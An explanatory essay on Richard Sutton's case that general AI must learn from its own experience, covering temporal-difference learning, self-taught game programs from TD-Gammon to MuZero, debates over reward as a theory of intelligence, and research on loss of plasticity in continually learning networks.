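# The argument that general AI must learn from its own experience, and what it implies for safety

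## What it means for a machine to learn from experience

Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about where a generally intelligent machine would get its knowledge. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward), holds that such a machine must learn from what happens when it acts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learn from what people have written. Many people who work with language models answer that human text is a good place to start, and that models can then learn from experience as well.

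The dispute took its present form in April 2025, when *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argued that agents will surpass people once they learn mainly from their own experience. David Silver was the first author of the papers on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Later, in the podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel put the case for language models to Sutton, and the two talked past each other for much of an hour, partly because of vocabulary. Words like "experience", "goal" and "model" have technical meanings in reinforcement learning, and Sutton's argument is hard to judge without them.

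### The loop

Reinforcement learning involves an agent, which learns, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each small time step, the environment sends the agent an observation (a camera image, a chess position, a line of text) and a single number, the reward. The agent sends back an action. The environment changes, partly because of that action, and the next observation and reward arrive. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, define experience as only these series of observations, actions and rewards. The agent has no other access to the world, and its observations usually leave a good deal out.

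The reward sets the goal, because the agent's task is to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Somebody has to choose what the reward measures, and the theory doesn't restrict that choice. Sutton's examples to Patel were winning for a chess player and getting nuts for a squirrel. He would also reward the agent for understanding its environment better.

The agent learns how much reward followed the action it took, but not which action was right or what the others would have earned, so it has to try things. A commuter who sticks with the first tolerable route will not discover a faster one, while one who tries a new street every morning will often be late. Every reinforcement learner has to balance using what has worked against testing what might work better, and there is no general solution to this problem.

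This differs from supervised learning, in which each example comes with its correct answer, as when a photograph is labeled "cat". In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton classes such examples as special training data, not experience, because they do not occur in an agent's ordinary interaction with the world. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he has illustrated the point with a video of an infant crawling around a play area and examining toys without being given labels.

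An agent's experience can include its interactions with people. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, including its interactions with humans. If a user complains about an assistant's bad advice, the complaint is part of that assistant's experience, but an archive of complaints about other assistants is not.

Sutton draws a stronger conclusion from the loop, that everything an agent knows about the world is ultimately a prediction about its own experience. This sounds natural for knowledge such as "if I stand on this foot it will hurt" but strained for "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and he concedes in his slides that the gap between the two kinds is large. The advantage of this view is that an agent can check its knowledge by comparing its predictions with what it then observes, without a person to mark the answer.

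### The four parts of an agent

Sutton divides an agent into four parts: perception, a policy, a value function and a world model. One of Silver and Sutton's imagined examples, a health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices, shows what each part does.

Perception turns observations into a state, a compact summary of the past that helps to predict and control what comes next. One heart-rate reading is not much use to the health assistant, so its state might include the trend of the past month, last night's sleep and the advice it gave yesterday. At each step, perception combines the old state with the latest action and observation to make a new one. Designers often build in a crude rule for making the state. For example, a well-known program for Atari video games used the last four frames of the screen. Sutton and colleagues call perception perhaps the least well understood of the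 four components.

The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action in each state. A minimal agent needs only perception and a policy. It reacts to its situation without estimating how well things are going.

A value function takes a state and estimates, as a single number, the total future reward the agent can expect from there. An action can bring a low reward and still lead to a state with a high value. If an AI assistant persuades its user to go for a hard run, the user may report feeling terrible that evening, which is a low reward, but be in a state from which better months will follow.

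The world model, which Sutton calls the transition model, takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state and reward. Silver and Sutton's assistant might use one to compare recommending a local gym with recommending a health podcast, by predicting the user's heart rate and sleep after each. An agent plans by imagining outcomes in this way, scoring them with its value function and adjusting its policy accordingly. The predictions can also cover longer periods, as in Sutton's example of Patel knowing how to get from California to Edmonton for the interview.

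Patel asked how a single number, the reward, could carry enough information to teach an agent a whole job. Sutton answered that the agent's world model learns from everything the agent observes, and the reward is only a small part of that. An office worker, for example, may go weeks without praise or blame and still learn who answers e-mails and which client hates phone calls.

### How a distant goal rewards an early move

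The value function has an exact definition. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives it as the expected discounted future reward, for an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. Written out:

v(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. With γ at 1, rewards count equally whenever they come.

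An agent does not know this quantity and has to estimate it. Write V(s) for its current estimate. Sutton's best-known contribution to the field, temporal-difference learning, improves the estimate after every single step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The agent was in state s, acted, received reward r and reached state s′. Before the step, it expected V(s). After the step, it has a slightly better-informed estimate, r + γV(s′), which combines the reward it received with what it now expects from the new state. The bracket holds the difference between the two estimates, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the agent had expected. The step size α (alpha) is a small fraction that sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

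Take chess, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 at every other moment, and with γ at 1. The total future reward is then 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it does not, so the value of a position is the probability of winning from it. Suppose the agent's estimate for the current position is 0.5. It captures a piece, and its estimate for the resulting position is 0.7. The capture itself earns no reward, so r is 0. With α at 0.1:

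V(s) ← 0.5 + 0.1 × [0 + 1 × 0.7 − 0.5] = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52

The agent has learned something before the game ends. The same +0.2 can also adjust the policy, making the agent more likely to choose the capture the next time this position comes up. Sutton told Patel that this rise in the expected outcome is what reinforces the move.

The gain then spreads to earlier positions. If the agent reaches the same position in a later game from one that it also rates at 0.5, its estimate for that earlier position rises to 0.502. Over many thousands of games, these tiny changes carry credit from the end of the game towards the opening. The agent corrects each estimate using a later estimate until the last move, when it uses the actual result. On a winning move r is 1 and there is no further state to evaluate, so an estimate of 0.9 rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.91.

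The agent corrects bad guesses in the same way. If the captured piece was bait and the opponent's reply leads to a position the agent rates at 0.3, the agent lowers its estimate from 0.7 to 0.66, which makes the capture slightly less attractive in future. A learner without a value function would have to wait for the result of the game and then credit every move in a win equally, including the blunders.

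In a simple game against a fixed opponent, where the agent can keep a separate table entry for every position, its estimates provably converge on the true values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Chess has far too many positions for a table, so a neural network has to estimate the values of positions it has not seen from those it has. The proof does not generally extend to this case.

Patel asked how this could work for someone building a company, where the payoff may come once in ten years. Sutton answered that the mechanism is the same: when the founder makes progress, the expected outcome rises, and the rise rewards the step that produced it. This description is plausible, but a chess program can learn what a captured piece is worth by playing millions of games, while a founder gets a handful of attempts at most. The founder's sense that signing a first customer is good news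 has to come from generalising what was learned in other situations. Sutton told Patel that the field has no methods that are good at generalising from one state to another.

### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a neural network, and what it learns in training is stored in its weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers usually set the weights in three stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of mostly human text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Then people rate or compare the model's answers, and further training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they preferred. In the third stage, reinforcement fine-tuning, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems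 or programs that must run, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

The third stage is reinforcement learning by any definition, because the model acts, something checks the result, and a reward follows. Today's language models have therefore not learned only by imitation, and the more precise question is what happens after training ends.

After training, the weights are normally frozen, so every user gets the same ones and no conversation changes them. The model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, does change. It includes the model's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents someone has added. If a customer tells a company's support chatbot on Monday that the returns address on the website is wrong, the chatbot can use the correction for the rest of that conversation. On Tuesday, with another customer, it will give out the wrong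 address again unless someone has saved the correction and placed it in the new context, or the developer has trained a new version.

Freezing the weights amounts to setting α to zero in the update rule, so the estimate stays the same however large the difference in the bracket is. This explains Sutton's remark to Patel that language models are never surprised by what happens next. Patel objected that a model can give a sensible prediction of a user's reply when asked. Sutton's point was that the model does not adjust when the prediction fails.

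Patel reasonably objected that models do adjust inside the context window. A model working on a mathematics problem will try one approach, notice that it is failing and switch to another. Sutton repeated that the models make no changes in response to what happens. Later in the interview, Patel brought up the knowledge of clients and company that a new employee gathers on the job, and Sutton replied that in a continual learner such information just goes into the weights. His own paper with Silver is more permissive. A footnote allows an agent to adapt by any means, whether by updating its weights or by adapting in context to feedback from the environment. By that definition, a frozen model with a long context and good saved notes already learns from experience to some degree, but by the definition Sutton defended to Patel, it does not. People who disagree about whether current systems "learn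 on the job" are often each using a different one of these definitions.

Where a system's data comes from is a separate question from whether the system keeps learning in use. A chess program can learn everything from its own games and then play in tournaments with frozen weights. Its knowledge comes from experience, but it will not learn to avoid a trap that has beaten it. Sutton wants systems that learn from their own experience and continue to do so in use. The Alberta Plan includes a principle called temporal uniformity, under which there are no special training periods, and an agent that learns at all learns at every step of its life. The plan presents this principle partly as a discipline and allows that it may sometimes be better to depart from it.

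### Episodes and streams

An episode is a short, self-contained task after which the agent starts afresh. For example, a user asks a chatbot a question, the chatbot answers, perhaps after a search or two, and little or nothing carries over to the next question. A game of chess is also an episode, so an agent can learn from experience even if all of that experience comes in episodes.

A stream is one unbroken sequence of actions and observations that lasts for the agent's whole lifetime. In Silver and Sutton's example, a health assistant would follow the same person's sleep, activity and diet for many months and change its advice based on how its earlier advice had worked.

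Episodes and streams differ in which rewards are summed to give an action's value. In an episode, the sum includes only rewards received before the episode ends, so an action gets no credit for later benefits. An assistant rewarded at the end of each conversation has no reason to recommend a training plan that will leave its user sore for two weeks but fitter by summer. In a stream, the later benefits count, and Silver and Sutton say that a single step may do harm in the short term and still serve the long-term goal.

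A stream, unlike a game, has no final result for a learner to wait for. The agent has to learn while the sequence is still going on, and the temporal-difference update suits this because it needs only the present step and the next one. Discounting suits it less well, because any fixed γ below 1 gives rewards in the far future almost no weight. The research programme that Sutton and colleagues set out therefore includes methods that aim to maximise the average reward per step, which still makes sense when the stream has no scheduled end.

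## 1992 to 2021: programs that taught themselves games, and the theory drawn from them

Most of the evidence that a machine can learn a difficult skill from its own experience comes from games. Between 1992 and 2019, researchers built a series of game programs that needed less and less human input, and Sutton and Silver later drew general theories of intelligence from these programs.

### Learning without human games

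TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro wrote for backgammon, was the first of these programs to reach the level of the best human players. It used Sutton's temporal-difference update, with a neural network as its value function. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains that the program played both sides, scoring every legal move by its expected outcome and choosing the best one. The network's weights started out random, so the early games were senseless and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games.

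Tesauro had already built Neurogammon, a program that learned from recorded expert games, so he could compare the two approaches. A version of TD-Gammon that was given only the positions of the checkers became about as good as Neurogammon after playing 200,000 games against itself. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's handcrafted features, which are extra inputs that encode expert concepts such as the strength of a blockade, and the new version surpassed every earlier backgammon program. A later version, which still used handcrafted features but no human games, lost to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Experts changed some of their standard opening moves after studying its play.

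Go was much harder. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui, and in March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), AlphaGo first studied 30 million moves by expert human players. One network learned to predict those moves and then improved through self-play, and a second learned to predict who would win.

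AlphaGo chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, as did every later program in the series. The program explores many possible sequences of moves from the current position, favouring moves that the policy rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried. When a sequence reaches a new position, the program estimates that position's value and uses the estimate to update the average for every move that led there. After exploring many sequences, it plays the move it has explored most. The search usually finds a better move than the policy alone would.

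AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, learned from its own search. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) started with a single network with random weights and had the program play itself, searching 1,600 imagined lines before each move. They trained the network to predict the move the search would choose and the eventual winner. As the network improved, the search became stronger and gave the network better examples to learn from. The program used no human games or handcrafted features.

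### What the match results show

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had trained for several months and beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the time limits used in the match against Lee.

This score does not by itself show that human games had held AlphaGo back, because the new program also had a better network. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the network changes in Elo points, a scale of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A newer type of network layer added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

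They also ran a fairer test by training an identical network to imitate human players. The imitating network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. This is good evidence against learning from imitation alone, but it isn't evidence for or against starting with imitation and then learning from self-play.

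The nearest thing to such a program was AlphaGo Master, which used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and network design but began from human games. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat Master 89–11. Master also kept some handcrafted features, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from the human games. Both sides of the later dispute about whether language models can start from human text can cite Master, which started from human games and was weaker than AlphaGo Zero but still surpassed every human player.

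### Removing the rest

AlphaGo Zero still used knowledge specific to Go, including the rules and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which did not use the symmetry. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with nearly identical settings, starting from the rules alone.

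AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the shogi champion Elmo after less than two. In matches of 100 games, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, 60–40. The short training times are a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games in parallel. AlphaZero searched more selectively than its opponents, examining 80,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million.

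*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. DeepMind used the same method for all the games but trained a separate network for each one, so the chess network could not play Go.

MuZero plans without being given the rules of the game. Earlier programs needed the rules to search, because they had to know what position each imagined move would lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero learns a world model instead. One part of the network turns the board or screen into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and reward after an imagined action, and a third produces the policy and value. Training makes only the policy, value and reward predictions accurate, so the internal state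 does not have to resemble a chessboard, and the model can leave out anything that makes no difference to planning.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari video games. Planning helped much less in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate in Atari. MuZero did not use the rules for planning, but its training games still took place inside software that applied them and declared the winner.

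### The Bitter Lesson

In a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued that AI methods able to use more computing power had repeatedly overtaken those built on human knowledge. Researchers usually plan as if the computing power available to them were fixed, which leaves adding human knowledge of the problem as the main way to improve a system. This helps for a while, but computing power gets exponentially cheaper, and much more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Sutton named search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computation.

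His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes, and neural networks have since replaced them.

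Sutton thought that human knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle but did in practice, because time spent on one is taken from the other and researchers become attached to their own approach. He also thought human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered," and argued that building in people's discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works.

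Sutton's argument generalizes from cases he picked, and some of those systems had human knowledge built in. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which in effect assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. AlphaGo Zero also used convolution and was given the rules of Go. The claim that designers should build in much less than they are inclined to is easier to defend than the claim that they should build in nothing.

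The essay is also ambiguous about what counts as human knowledge. The winning speech systems learned from huge training sets of speech that people had produced. So the essay's examples count against knowledge that researchers write into a system, but much less clearly against learning from data that people have produced. Language models learn from such data, and in 2025 Sutton told Patel that it was "an interesting question" whether they were a case of the bitter lesson.

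### Reward as a theory of intelligence

*The Bitter Lesson* recommended learning but left open what the agent should learn to do. Sutton had given an answer in 2004 with the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number (quoted in lecture slides from McGill University, 2022). In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that all the abilities that make up intelligence can be explained as ways for an agent to get as much reward as possible from its surroundings.

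The 2004 claim is about goals, while the 2021 claim is about where abilities come from. "Reward is Enough" gives the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 whenever it collects a round pebble. To collect a great many, the agent will need to recognise pebbles, handle them and find its way to beaches. Understanding tides, persuading people to join in, using vehicles and perhaps founding a company will then help. The agent gets no reward for language or social skill, but it needs both to get more pebbles. The paper lists perception, language, social intelligence, generalisation and imitation among the abilities expected to arise this way. It concludes that a powerful enough reinforcement learner could be a route to artificial general intelligence.

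All this depends on a rich environment, since an agent in an empty room with one pebble would not learn to talk. AlphaZero gives the claim some support on a small scale. Its only reward was the result of the game, yet it discovered each of the 12 most common human chess openings on its own. The wider claim had no comparable evidence, and course slides from McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment.

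Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), complained that the hypothesis was so vague as to be almost meaningless and was presented without specific evidence. The complaint has some merit, because almost any useful ability can be described afterwards as serving some reward. A squirrel's memory helps it find nuts, but that memory is a product of evolution, and it does not follow that a machine rewarded for finding nuts would acquire a memory in any reasonable amount of time.

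### Can one number express every goal?

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that agents learn by maximising reward but object to reducing the reward to one number. Silver and his co-authors had said that a single number can represent several objectives as a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum cannot reach every sensible compromise. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between three routes, which score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and 4 for both. If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced route always totals 4 and one of the extreme routes always totals at least 5, so the robot will never choose the balanced route, even if its owner prefers it. Some preferences, such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties", cannot in general be turned into a single number.

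They also argue that an agent which sees only the total cannot adapt quickly when priorities change, since it never learned which part of the reward came from what. Animals seem to keep the parts separate. The brain assigns food a higher value when the animal is hungry, and pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait. Vamplew and colleagues point out that dopamine, which might seem to be a single reward signal in the brain, responds to unexpected reward. That makes it more like the bracket in Sutton's update rule than like the reward itself.

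In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the present situation and action. For example, suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and its task is to press the same colour in both, either red or blue. Whatever rewards we attach to the four buttons, the total for red–red plus the total for blue–blue equals the total for red–blue plus the total for blue–red, because both sums include each button's reward once. The two correct policies therefore can't both earn more than the two wrong ones.

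These objections are correct, but designers can get around many of them. If the agent's state includes the last colour it pressed, a reward for matching colours solves the button problem. If the robot receives its reward at the end of the trip, the designer can set that reward equal to the lower of the two scores, so that the balanced route earns the most. A single number can express much more when it can depend on what has happened so far, but somebody has to work out the right formula in advance.

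Silver and his co-authors had anticipated part of the dispute, arguing that multiple objectives are a special case that a solution to the general problem would also cover. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is itself a special case of multiple rewards. They concede that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and that an agent with one might develop several internal objectives, as evolution's single objective of reproduction produced animals with many drives. But they think it more practical to design the objectives explicitly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how best to build such agents and, separately, about the danger of unrestricted maximisation.

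In his slides, Sutton responds to a more intuitive objection, that reward, a single number, seems too small and even demeaning beside goals like raising a family or saving the planet. He answers mostly that AI researchers are coming to accept reward. Their acceptance is evidence that reward is a useful way to state problems, but only weak evidence that it is sufficient for intelligence.

### Why the successes stayed in closed worlds

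Games have several properties that make this kind of learning work and that most jobs lack. Software can play a game of Go in seconds, and a terrible move does no harm. Tesauro noted in 1995 that a program learning to trade would be limited to a fixed amount of historical data, while a backgammon program could generate as many games as it needed. Without a simulator, the experience required would be hard to gather. Even a version of MuZero that Schrittwieser and colleagues designed to need less experience used 200 million frames per Atari game, or about 39 days of non-stop play at 60 frames per second.

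Games also end, and their rules determine who won. TD-Gammon could learn from its random early play because the dice and the forward movement of the checkers eventually brought every game to a result. A new agent running a business at random would go bankrupt, and it would be unclear which of its decisions caused the failure. Self-play also gives the learner an opponent that improves at the same rate. This is hard to find outside games, since a program that manages a hospital's schedule, for example, has no opponent.

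Learning the rules, as MuZero did, solves only one of these problems. Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped it would allow applications in robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants, where no perfect simulator exists. But an agent in those settings must still gather experience in the real world, and someone must still decide what counts as success. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, looked beyond games to "other structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials.

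The rules of Go also never change. AlphaGo Zero trained on positions drawn at random from its most recent 500,000 games, which kept old and new situations mixed, and Silver and colleagues reported no catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. An agent that learns from one continuous stream instead meets situations in the order they occur.

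## 2022 to 2024: why neural networks struggle to keep learning

Standard neural networks learn poorly from a single continuous stream of experience. Sutton's group at the University of Alberta worked on this problem while most of the field turned to language models.

### The Alberta Plan

The group published its research programme, the Alberta Plan, in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. That summer, Sutton told an audience that the plan was "a direct run" at the prize of understanding intelligence, according to *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'* (2022), published by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where he is a fellow.

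The plan's agent has to learn from its own experience at every step and make good use of limited computing power. Its environment may contain other intelligent agents that it can cooperate or compete with. In keeping with *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton and colleagues give low priority to methods built on human knowledge.

The plan has twelve steps, ordered so that each difficulty first appears in its simplest form. In step 1, a learner predicts a number from a fixed set of inputs while the right answer slowly drifts. An expert normally picks the step size α by hand, so the plan calls for an algorithm that sets a separate step size for each input, large for relevant inputs and small for the rest. In step 2, the learner must build its own features by combining inputs, and discard poor features to make room for better ones. Steps 3 to 6 extend this to predicting the future, choosing actions and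 handling tasks that never end. Steps 7 to 9 add planning with a learned world model.

In step 10, the agent sets its own subtasks. Suppose a robot has found that being at a door is a useful feature. It makes reaching the door a subtask, learns a policy for getting there, and learns to predict where that policy will leave it. It can then plan a trip across a building in a few large moves instead of thousands of small ones. In step 11, an architecture called Oak, the agent continually reviews all of these parts. If the prediction about the door never helps with planning, the agent deletes it along with its subtask and tries another. Step 12 uses such an agent to increase the abilities of a second agent, which may be a person.

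Sutton and his co-authors call the plan provisional and say its last steps are less concrete than the others. Nearly all of the plan depends on networks that can keep learning for a lifetime.

### A world too big to learn in advance

Khurram Javed, then Sutton's doctoral student, argued in a March 2023 talk that agents have reason to keep learning because none will ever have learned everything it needs. He and Sutton published the argument in 2024 as the big world hypothesis. According to Amii's summary (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is many times larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy or value function.

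A toy example shows why this favours learning on the spot. Suppose an agent has a single adjustable number, w, with which to predict a signal. The signal is +1 in one room and −1 in another, the agent spends 100 steps in each room before moving, and it has no capacity to represent which room it is in. The best fixed prediction is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 at every step. Now let the agent keep learning:

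w ← w + 0.5 × (signal − w)

When the agent that keeps learning enters the second room, w is close to 1, so its prediction is wrong by 2, then by 1, then by 0.5, and so on. The squared errors (4 + 1 + 0.25 + …) add up to about 5.3 per visit, or 0.05 per step. This is about 20 times lower than the squared error of the agent with a fixed w. More training beforehand would not help that agent, because it already has the best fixed value.

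The result depends on the agent being too small and the world staying steady for a while. With a second number and a way to tell the rooms apart, the agent could learn both answers once and stop learning. If the signal flipped at every step, the learning agent's average squared error would be about 1.8, worse than always predicting 0. Much of life resembles the original example. A household robot needs to know the house it is in this year, and could not store the layout of every house.

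*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Javed and Sutton expect the big world hypothesis to hold even as computing power grows exponentially, partly because an agent with more computing power can sense the world in more detail and so has more to model. It contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that large networks trained on different data are converging on the same representation of reality. If that is right, an agent could learn the underlying rules in simulation and work in the real world without further learning. The two sides disagree about how far the world can be compressed, and more computing power alone will not settle that.

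Researchers also disagree about how to study the question. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same picture of a small agent that cannot store everything there is to learn about its world. Experimenters usually impose this constraint by limiting the agent's size. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) argues that such limits can be arbitrary and may hide the benefits of scaling up. It instead studies agents that are constrained at any size because they are part of the environment they try to predict.

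### Two ways to fail

A network that learns continually has to keep what it knows while learning new things. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of what it already knows. If a network learns to recognise birds and then trains only on aircraft, it will get worse at birds, because both tasks use the same weights and nothing protects the old skill as the new examples change them. Loss of plasticity means that, after a long series of tasks, the network learns the next one worse than a newly initialised network would. This is a problem even when the network doesn't need to remember the earlier tasks.

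Researchers have known about forgetting since the 1980s and have written extensively about it. Psychologists noticed loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000, but it received much less attention. Developers usually avoid both problems by retraining. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), developers who have a lot of new data to add most often throw the existing network away and start again with a fresh one, which learns from everything collected so far. For a language model, this can cost millions of dollars.

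In the paper, published in *Nature*, Sutton and his co-authors set out to show that standard methods lose plasticity. Their main test used a version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 classes of 700 images each. They paired the classes to make a long series of two-way choices, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network with 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 others. They never went back to old tasks, so forgetting could not lower the score. The tasks did not get harder either, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

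The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they had fallen to about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixel values. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a drop from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Guessing would score 50%, so the network was still learning, but its error rate had doubled and its hidden layers no longer helped much. The step size affected when the decline began, but none of the values tried prevented it. The experimenters also reset the output layer whenever the task changed, which gave the network a hint that a real stream of data would not provide.

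In a second test, an 18-layer network learned to classify images from the CIFAR-100 dataset, starting with five classes and adding five more at a time until it had all 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting was again not the cause, because the network kept training on the old classes.

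The most relevant test for an experiential agent was a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that earned reward for moving forwards. It learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that developers also use on language models. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. When Dohare and colleagues held the friction constant, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the ant was failing every episode. A reinforcement learner's behaviour changes as it learns, which changes the data it collects, so even an agent in a fixed environment faces a continual learning problem.

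### Continual backpropagation

As the networks lost plasticity, their weights grew, which tends to slow learning. Their units, the simple neuron-like elements that make up each layer, became more alike. Many units also died, meaning that they output zero for every example. The usual kind of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, and if this happens for every example, training doesn't correct the unit and its incoming weights stop changing. In a test on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks.

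A new network has none of these problems, because its weights start as small random numbers. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps supplying a little of this randomness for as long as the network learns. It trains the network as usual, but after each weight update it also does the following in every hidden layer.

First, it updates a utility score u for each unit:

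u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit scores highly if it produces large outputs and the next layer gives them large weights. A dead unit's score shrinks by 1% per update, so it falls by almost two thirds over 100 updates.

Next, the algorithm counts the units older than a maturity threshold, multiplies that number by a replacement rate and adds the result to a running total of units due for replacement. In the CIFAR-100 test, the last layer had 512 units and the rate was 0.00001, so the total grew by about 0.005 per update and reached one after roughly 200 updates.

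When the total passes one, the algorithm resets the mature unit with the lowest utility. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the reset does not disturb what the network currently computes. The unit's utility and age also return to zero. Without the maturity threshold, the algorithm would reset the same unit next because its utility is zero. The threshold was 100 updates in the ImageNet test and 1,000 in the CIFAR-100 test.

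This restored most of what the networks had lost. On ImageNet, continual backpropagation maintained its performance over 5,000 tasks and did better than every other method. On CIFAR-100, it closed the gap with networks trained from scratch. In the constant-friction test, the ant kept improving for the full 50 million steps. The ant results needed some L2 regularisation, an old technique that pulls all weights towards zero, because without it the algorithm was very sensitive to its settings.

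Dohare and colleagues concluded that lasting plasticity requires a continual injection of randomness. Their results give this good but only partial support, which varies with the task. L2 regularisation adds no randomness, yet on its own it let the ImageNet network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. On the scrambled digits, though, it only slowed the decline, and in the ant test it made the weights so small that the robot could not commit to good behaviour.

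The tests also provide little evidence about forgetting, because one did not measure performance on old tasks and another kept training on old classes. Sutton has since called forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but the *Nature* experiments do not show this.

### Learning from each observation once

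Most deep reinforcement learning does not learn directly from the stream of experience. The program that learned Atari games from the screen in 2015 kept a large buffer of past experience and trained on random samples from it, because it became unstable when it learned from each step as it came. Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), from the same university, set out to do without the buffer in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, which they have since revised.

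They first measured how bad the problem was. They cut the buffers of three standard algorithms to a single step, and also tested two older algorithms, designed for streams, with deep networks. Across 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, all five typically performed close to random, even with the best of 30 settings for each task. The three standard algorithms recovered only when their buffers were large again.

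Their remedy, Stream-X, builds on temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of which weights mattered in recent steps, so that one unexpected result can correct several earlier estimates without a stored copy of what happened. Stream-X adds three safeguards. It rescales observations and rewards, so that games scored in thousands and games scored in ones give the learner rewards of similar size. It also normalises the signals inside each layer and starts the network with few connections, which reduces interference between unrelated situations.

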